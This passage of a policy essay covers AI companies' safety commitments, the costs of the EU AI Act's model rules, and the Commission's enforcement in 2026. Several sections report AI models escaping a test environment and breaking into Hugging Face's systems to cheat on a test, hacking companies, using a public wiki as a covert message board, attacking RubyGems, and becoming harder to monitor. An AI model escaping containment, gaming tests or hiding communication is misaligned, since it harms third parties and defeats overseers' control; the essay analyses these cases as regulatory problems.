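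Anthropic made the most important change, and explained it at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, an early model for the frameworks promised in Seoul, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

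Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed growing competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The argument about pausing alone is serious, because if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the world gets the same dangerous technology from less careful companies. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. It also supports the critics of self-regulation, who warned that year that competition would punish careful companies. Anthropic came first in two of the three safety rankings in which it appeared, and it still gave competition as a reason for dropping its best-known commitment.

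The old promise already had an exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones and the extra risk from Anthropic was therefore small. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Although the new policy dropped a promise about what Anthropic would do, it added valuable, stronger promises about what the company would disclose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and on outside review of them, and METR's criticism of the August report came out of that kind of review. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, so anyone checking its compliance has to know which version applied at the time.

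Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. It is less clear that Anthropic violated the Seoul commitments. They let a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did, which makes them very hard to violate. On this reading of the commitments, xAI and Google DeepMind are more open to criticism, although Anthropic gave up more of what it had promised.

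Some voluntary commitments now have legal force. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The threat of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also another reason to weaken the wording, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

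### When Twitter left the disinformation code

Twitter and other platforms signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, which included measures such as denying advertising income to people who spread disinformation. Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company, and the Future of Life Institute later cited the exit in its case against codes of conduct for AI.

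Twitter's exit from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation did not exempt it from the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. That December the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Act against the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against manipulated information. The code had given the Commission no power to investigate, so without the Act it could only have complained.

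The disinformation code survived Twitter's exit because most other big platforms stayed in at the time. The exit still mattered, because a company that plans to do less about disinformation has the most reason to leave, so a voluntary code tends to lose the members that regulators worry about most. Meta's refusal to sign the AI code of practice leaves a similar gap, but the AI Act still binds Meta, whereas Twitter faced no equivalent law for its first three months outside the disinformation code.

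### Companies that held back in 2026

Companies have also shown restraint that no published promise clearly required. In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, it found thousands of such flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

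Law doesn't seem to explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos from most of its customers, since the company made that decision itself. Reputation might explain some of it, because announcing that a product is too powerful to sell is very good publicity. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Still, Anthropic gave up sales, and a major attack using its model could have ruined the company. It had reasons of both conviction and self-interest to be cautious, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each mattered.

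Anthropic held the model back two months after deleting its promise to pause, so it was more cautious than its new policy required. In June it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards it considered sufficient. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, evidently believing that Anthropic had not been cautious enough.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an accident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains these models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use.

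OpenAI did not necessarily pause out of principle, since it had obvious reasons to want control of its own models. The AI Act may also have played a part, because its top-tier duties cover risks that arise during development and the Commission had been able to enforce them since August. But an 11-day pause is long for this industry, and the new rules on internet access will probably slow some research permanently. The safety cases are the most promising part because a reviewer can examine a written argument and find the weak step, though for now OpenAI itself decides whether its arguments are good enough.

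The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a lower score on a hacking test when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The score fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot was going to let anyone download the model, and users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so it made sense to leave out some of the knowledge.

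Moonshot gave up fairly little. Its previous model had scored only 33%, and the new one is much better at hacking, though not as good as Moonshot could have made it. The Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute describes deal mainly with unlawful content, not hacking skills, so Moonshot more likely held back because of reputation or conviction than because of the law. Moonshot was not one of the 16 companies that made promises in Seoul. Mistral, which was one of them, has not published the framework it promised.

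All three cases involve hacking or a model that got past its limits, where an accident would be sudden, public and easy to blame on the developer. Companies have strong reasons to prevent such accidents even without a law, but weaker reasons to spend money preventing harm that is slow and hard to trace, such as a model that makes thousands of hiring decisions slightly less fair. The restraint developers showed in 2026 is good evidence that they take some dangers seriously, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat the problems that worried the AI Now Institute.

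### What the scores measure

The four assessments agree on some companies and disagree on others:

| Company | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025, Wan and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, July 2026, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | 33% | C |
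| Google | 77% | −6 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | No score in 2024 | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | −37 | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on every measure of safety promises or practices, and xAI and Mistral do badly on nearly every measure. This agreement carries less weight because all four research teams relied heavily on documents that the companies chose to publish. The rankings also depend a good deal on what is measured. Google and Meta score about the same for their frameworks, but Google does much better on the other measures. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for transparency but only 53% for the White House promises.

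A score is nearly all the evidence needed for promises that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company published a framework by February 2025 as promised, whether it released model cards, and whether a new version of a policy is weaker than the old one. Outsiders did notice when companies broke such promises, as the three governments had hoped in 2023, but this was often not enough to make the companies comply. The six signatories without frameworks drew public criticism, and at least two of them still had not published one by mid-2026.

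Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to score. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. The White House signatories also scored worst on weight security, so it is the promise outsiders know least about. Weight security matters a great deal because a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's monitoring.

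Customers and regulators can't tell from any of these scores whether a particular model is safe. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point about the July grades, which mix technical tests with governance and transparency. The institute counts safety benchmark results, but it calls them a floor and notes that they miss much real-world harm. Transparency scores depend on how much a company discloses, so a company with a dangerous model could score very well and one with a harmless model could fail. Anthropic got the best overall grade in the same year that it built a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

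## What binding rules cost, and who bears the cost

Companies often break voluntary promises, but binding rules would still be a mistake if they did more harm than the broken promises. In 2023, opponents of strict rules for models feared that the rules would hurt Europe most, because its developers were small and far behind American ones. They gave almost no figures, but some of the costs are fairly easy to estimate.

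### The letters of 2023

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, sent *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* to about nine members on 28 April 2023. It asked for lighter rules for open-source models than for services like ChatGPT, requirements in proportion to a model's actual risk, and public supercomputers for European researchers. LAION worried that "one size fits all" rules would entrench large firms with closed models. Google has lawyers who can handle compliance, but a university group that releases a model may have none, and may have no contact with the people who modify it.

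This is a good argument against treating every foundation model as high-risk, but not for self-regulation. LAION supported AI oversight and wanted a secure public facility for testing the riskiest systems. Open Future, which opposed self-regulation later that year, shared the concern about open source. It joined LAION, GitHub and Hugging Face in EleutherAI's position paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, on how the final law could support open development.

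In June about 150 executives and others, including the heads of Siemens and Renault and all three founders of Mistral, signed a second open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that the Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases" and create "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". They thought innovative companies might move abroad and investors might withdraw their money, but they didn't estimate any of these costs.

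The signatories also wanted binding rules, writing that a duty of care, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced". They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert EU body to work out the details, which is closer to the final Act than to the non-paper of that November. One signatory, the law professor Philipp Hacker, wrote on Verfassungsblog in December that the final minimum standards for models were "extremely weak".

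### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

France and Germany each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI: Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, collected evidence of how both companies lobbied:

- Mistral had only 22 employees, but it met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding in April 2023.
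- Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, formerly France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he had said "we need more regulation".
- Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Its lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German government's position.

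Corporate Europe Observatory infers from this that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". They clearly had remarkable access, and the founder of another French start-up, Dust, boasted that the state had announced something he had suggested a week earlier. But Slovenia had proposed exempting general-purpose AI in 2021, before Mistral existed. The lobbying probably strengthened a view that many officials already held, and it may help explain why the governments pressed that view so hard, so late in the negotiations.

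Critics also suspected Mistral of working for Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies were negotiating a partnership while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act. In February 2024 they announced a deal that included a €15 million investment. Some people involved in the negotiations over the Act had noticed that the American companies lobbied less towards the end. This doesn't establish that Mistral acted on Microsoft's behalf, since it had its own reasons to want lighter rules. But the deal weakened the argument that exempting models would make Europe independent, because Mistral was going to train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers.

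After the Act was agreed, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said the current version was "fine". Both had an interest in presenting the outcome as a success, but their remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the final rules would ruin European developers.

### What a model developer would pay

The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit published just before the final negotiations. It costed the Parliament's Article 28b, not the law that the EU later adopted. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed:

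- €362,500 for five extra staff to evaluate the model for three months, on San Francisco salaries;
- €101,162 for an outside evaluation, including about ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

Larger models take longer to evaluate, but the cost rises much more slowly than the investment:

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of complying | Share |
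|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it measured compliance costs as a share of investment, which makes them look small. Its investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for its next model. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs "tens of millions of Euros". If that means €30 million, compliance would add about 3%, not 0.42%. A company that can spend €30 million on one model can still afford that.

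The estimate is less reliable for small developers. It assumes that every model needs staff costing €41 million a year, a figure derived from OpenAI's accounts. Without those salaries, the investment in a 10^24 model falls to about €19 million, and compliance rises to about 4% of it. For a model trained with a tenth as much compute, the €360,000 for documentation and quality management would equal almost a fifth of the hardware cost. LAION was therefore right to worry about a single set of duties for everyone. The final Act's two tiers and open-source exemption address much of this problem.

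More thorough outside reviews would cost more than The Future Society assumed. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or nearly 140 days of work in total. At $3,000 a day, that comes to about $400,000, which is still very little compared with the cost of a leading model.

Delay could easily cost more than all of this. The Future Society expected the internal evaluation of a 10^25 model to take four months. If that held up the whole release and the company's cost of capital were 10% a year, the delay alone would cost nearly €8 million on an investment of €234 million. Losing customers to a faster competitor could cost even more. A developer can avoid much of the delay by testing during training, but having to wait for a regulator or a scarce outside evaluator could be expensive even if the evaluation is cheap. The estimate also leaves out liability, incident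 reporting and the cost of fixing whatever the tests find.

### Figures that describe something else

People often quote much larger numbers against the Act, but most of them don't measure the cost of regulating models:

- The Commission's impact assessment expected the rules to add 6–10% to investment in high-risk systems, as *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports.
- *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000, or an extra 17% in development costs, without separating high-risk systems from models.
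- The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats the Commission's projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 as a measure of the burden on smaller firms. This total doesn't show how much, if any, comes from the model rules.
- The €500 billion a year in CECIMO's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) is an estimate for all regulation across the EU economy.

The figures for high-risk systems show that small firms are the most exposed. The Commission estimated that a quality management system would cost about €330,000. That is minor for the developer of a leading language model, but it could be a third of annual revenue for a software firm with sales of €1 million and a single CV-sorting product. A firm that already has such a system would pay less.

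### Moving the cost downstream

If the model's developer is exempt, someone still has to pay to find out whether the model is safe and accurate enough for a product. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 article on the OECD's AI policy site, pointed out that under the Commission's original proposal, downstream firms would have risked fines of up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for faults in someone else's model. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) describes how the largest American companies had earlier campaigned for a similar arrangement, with "downstream deployers" responsible for compliance.

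If a thousand firms each spend €10,000 checking the same model for the same faults, they spend €10 million in total, ten times what The Future Society thought the developer of a 10^25 model would need to spend. Having the developer do the checks saves money only where they are the same for every customer. Each firm still has to test the model in its own product, so duties on developers reduce downstream costs but can't eliminate them.

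*A law for foundation models* also conceded part of the industry's case, warning that applying Article 28b to every developer would strengthen OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had the money and staff to comply quickly. It proposed limiting Article 28b to the most capable models. The three governments rejected a tiered approach like this in their non-paper, although it would have exempted most of the small developers they wanted to help.

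Some supporters also claim that binding rules help business by building trust. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, made this argument in October 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The evidence is mixed. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) mostly welcomed the Act because it set common standards and created a level playing field, but Meta cited a survey in which only 20% of European founders expected the Act to help their business. The interviews and the survey both concern the Act as a whole, and neither measures whether customers buy more AI because the law covers models.

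### Whether the rules held European developers back

By January 2025 Mistral was the only European start-up that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). Well-funded rivals in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. Those rivals can't have spent much on complying with the model rules, because the rules didn't apply until August 2025 and Britain is outside the EU. The prospect of regulation might have put off some investors, but the price of computing power is a simpler explanation for their decline.

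Christoph Schuhmann, a founder of LAION, told Hahn in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that a supercomputer with about 25,000 chips, the number OpenAI was thought to have used for GPT-4, would cost around €2 billion. The Future Society put the hardware for GPT-4 at about €413 million. On either estimate, a compliance bill of about €1 million would be small next to what a European competitor had to spend on hardware.

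Italy's ban on ChatGPT shows that European regulation can take an AI product off the market, but the ban rested on data protection law, which would have applied even if the AI Act had exempted models. Copyright is a separate source of costs, which self-regulation under the AI Act would not have removed either. Mensch has complained that a fragmented legal environment puts European developers at a disadvantage, and he wants major AI firms to pay a levy to Europe's cultural sector, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

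### The campaign to stop the clock

Opponents made the economic argument again in 2025, as the model rules were about to take effect. In May, Meta sent the German government a paper, now in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), asking the EU to pause the Act for at least two years. Meta objected to regulating general-purpose models at all and wrote that the feared systemic risks had "not materialised". That claim became harder to defend by 2026, given what models could do in hacking tests. Meta's complaint about timing was fairer, since the code of practice was late.

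On 3 July, 46 executives made a similar request in a letter, asking for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). They accepted the need for regulation but thought the rules were unclear and overlapping. Four months earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said that regulation was "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (2025). Mistral signed the code within a month of the letter. It seems to have wanted more time and clearer rules rather than an exemption.

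The Commission refused a general pause that July. In November it proposed changes to the Act, and the companies' requests on models began to differ more:

- Meta's German subsidiary asked in March 2026 for a pause until at least August 2028, with the model rules included. In *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, it also wanted the AI Office to have a legal mandate to promote innovation when enforcing the Act.
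- Mistral AI asked in its policy "playbook" for clearer documentation duties, defined thresholds for systemic risk, and access to regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test products under a regulator's supervision. It also wanted standards and guidelines to be available before new rules applied.

The July 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems but left those for models in force. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", arguing that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. But the delay does help the smaller firms that build such systems, which find fixed compliance costs hardest to bear. Meta had asked for relief for models but didn't get it.

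In November 2026, The Future Society and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the model rules fully. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to verify what developers declare about their compute and test results, and they argue that this would benefit European companies. It might, because most companies with top-tier models are American or Chinese. But the French company Mistral has top-tier models too, and much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of Mistral's budget than of Google's.

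## How the EU has applied and enforced the classification

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models became binding in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has mostly asked companies questions. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had formally evaluated a model, ordered a developer to change one or fined anyone under the model rules.

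### A year without powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that in the first year the AI Office could talk to developers but not compel them. The European Commission calls these talks "technical compliance dialogues" and says they remain its preferred tool, so in one important way "nothing changes in August".

Talks did not always get regulators access to the models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, EU institutions wanted to examine the model's hacking abilities. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber. The offer was welcome, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate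 AI* pointed out that EU regulators still depended on companies to volunteer access.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos after August if necessary. By 10 September ENISA was testing both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission has not announced any order requiring this access, so the companies probably agreed to it. They may have been more willing because the Commission could now require it.

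### The powers that began in August 2026

| Article | What the Commission can do | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission sends the provider a request |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | The Commission specifies the access it needs and a deadline |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Usually follows a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding |
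| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond |

The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and the €15 million limit to smaller ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, while The Future Society estimated that complying would cost about €1 million per model. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or refuses access to a model. It needs this power because the provider holds most of the evidence.

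A recall, the Commission's strongest power, is easiest if the developer runs the model on its own servers, since it can switch the model off for European customers. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can stop offering new copies but can't retrieve the old ones. Recalls are therefore least effective against open models, including those of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### How far this is external review

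An evaluation under Article 92 is external review, because the developer does not control the evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they use and prepare later models for them.

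On paper, an Article 92 evaluation is stronger than METR's access at Anthropic, which the company controlled. But METR's review took place, while an Article 92 evaluation happens only if the Commission decides to start one.

Unlike in a licensing system, the burden of proof is on the Commission. An AI model can go on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to intervene, so the model usually stays available if the evidence is unclear.

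The implementing regulation lets the Commission act quickly by ordering interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. This power is the closest thing in the EU system to a veto over a release, but it is much narrower than a licensing requirement because the Commission cannot use it against a dangerous model whose developer has followed the rules.

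The Commission may also have trouble finding evaluators who are both independent and competent. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider shared ownership, management or staff, as well as contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that build them. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible while there are so few qualified evaluators. Providers can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

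### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they did it to cheat on the test they were taking. One of the models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

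Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a corporate blog post, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Commission officials disputed this, telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public, according to a news agency report on Euronext.

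If the officials are right, Benifei's complaint was unfair to the Commission, although the Parliament and the public may well have found out from the blog. The officials didn't say how much earlier the companies had told them. A few hours' notice would have given the Commission time to prepare a statement but not to investigate.

Even with more notice, it was unclear whether the Commission could have acted under the AI Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the Act largely exempts what developers do before release. Article 2(8), as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Uuk reports that the New York Times described the Hugging Face case as a murky area for enforcement.

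There are at least three arguments for applying the Act anyway:

- If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for activity before release would not cover further tests of it.
- The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But this clause seems meant for deliberate trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, and OpenAI had tried to keep its test isolated.
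- Article 55 requires providers of top-tier models to deal with risks that come from development. That requirement would mean very little if nothing before release counted.

The last argument is probably the best. If it is right, a developer that sells a top-tier model in the EU is also responsible for risks from that model's development. But even then, the Act would not cover a research model that never goes on sale in Europe. It may therefore not cover OpenAI's accident in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet.

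The exemption makes sense for the products that the Act's drafters first had in mind. An unfinished CV sorter can't reject anyone until an employer uses it, so there is little reason to burden its developer with paperwork before then. But an agent that can break out of a test can harm strangers before it has any customers, so the idea that risk comes from use does not fit it well unless testing counts as use. Legislators could keep the exemption for most research but apply the security and incident-reporting duties to top-tier models from the start of training. Developers already have to notify the Commission of such models, sometimes well before release.

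The definition of a "serious incident" may leave another gap. It covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Someone could argue that a break-in that does little lasting damage is none of these, even if it shows that a developer has lost control of a model.

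### From questions to more questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

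The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, did not find them simple. They showed that the AI Office expected companies to have used the first year to prepare. By August, a company should have checked whether its models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, written its documentation, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to meet the same standards.

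The Commission did not name the companies. Cornelißen reports that it wrote mainly to those not already in informal talks with the AI Office, and would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request. Focusing on companies outside those talks was a reasonable way to start, since the AI Office knew least about them. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* rightly stresses that a request for information is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

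The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September. Regnier told reporters it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that companies reduce risks, and in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced". This was an exaggeration, because the high-risk rules had just been postponed and the Commission had so far only requested information.

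By then OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and had sent the Commission an incident report. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. On the day of Regnier's warning, researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May.

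In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. That finding supports the case for a legal power to demand information, although Euronews also reported that legal experts disagreed over whether the Act covered the incidents.

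The Commission followed up with both companies in November, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission took about four months to open formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which is not a long time for a regulator. The AI Office sent its first requests within about three weeks. The groups behind the November open letter still want the AI Office to be ready to use its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. An Article 92 evaluation of one of the models involved in the summer's incidents would be a sensible next step, because the Commission could then check the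 developers' answers against its own tests.

### No public list of top-tier models

The Commission does not seem to have published the list of top-tier models that the Act requires. There is also no public decision in which the Commission puts a model in the top tier on its own initiative, or accepts or rejects a provider's argument that its model should not be there.

Models above the compute threshold belong in the top tier even without a decision by the Commission. The additional questions about Article 55 show that the AI Office already treats some companies as providers of such models. It probably has an unpublished working list.

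Because there is no public list, a software firm that builds on a model may not know whether the developer has the stricter duties, so it can't easily tell whether it has grounds for a complaint. Researchers can't check whether the Commission treats similar models alike, or whether any developer has avoided the top tier by arguing that its model is harmless, and on what evidence. In September the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

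The Act protects trade secrets, but a list of names would hardly reveal any. Publishing the list would be among the easiest improvements the Commission could make.

### About 40 people

When the enforcement powers began, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to Stan. The New York Times put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people in late September, and reported that budget limits and staff shortages had hampered enforcement. Five members of the European Parliament had already written a letter about the office's resources in May. In another letter, eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

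Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-changing technology. This criticism probably carries more weight from an ally than from campaigners who have always wanted stricter enforcement.

Forty people may be enough for a few thorough investigations. In principle, ten of them could carry out four reviews at once on the scale of METR's at Anthropic. But METR's staff had years of practice, and Anthropic gave them access. The AI Office is still building its expertise, and it must also read the answers from more than 30 companies, deal with complaints and follow new models as they come out. It can't examine every top-tier model in depth, so it will have to choose among them.

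The office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). It also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, which could be especially useful for revealing dangers that a developer's published documents leave out.

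Political pressure, as well as staffing, limits enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules, and that the criticism grew after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Most leading developers are American, so a large fine or a recall could lead to a trade dispute. The Commission therefore has political reasons to prefer quiet dialogue even when it has the evidence to go further.

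### What the 2026 amendment changed for models

The AI omnibus amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators rushed it through to delay the high-risk rules before they began to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They delayed those rules mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. General-purpose models already had the code of practice as a substitute for standards, which probably made it easier to leave their rules in force.

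The amendment kept the basic duties and the two tiers but changed who supervises products built on the models. Under the amended *Article 75*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold its own CV sorter, the AI Office would supervise both the product and the model. If a small firm built one on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the firm, while the AI Office would still supervise OpenAI.

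Putting the model and the product under one supervisor makes sense when one company makes both, because an investigator can follow a fault from one to the other. It also reduces the EU's dependence on national authorities, many of which were not ready. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which contact point would handle AI supervision. But the arrangement gives more work to an office that is already short of staff.

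The amendment also makes it easier for developers to look for bias. EU data protection law strictly limits the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health, which developers may need to find out whether a model treats some groups worse than others. The original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU extended it to providers of other systems and models, where using the data is strictly necessary and the provider applies safeguards. The amendment does not require model developers to look for such bias.

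From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, if its provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban can therefore apply to a general-purpose image generator even if its provider never intended this use.

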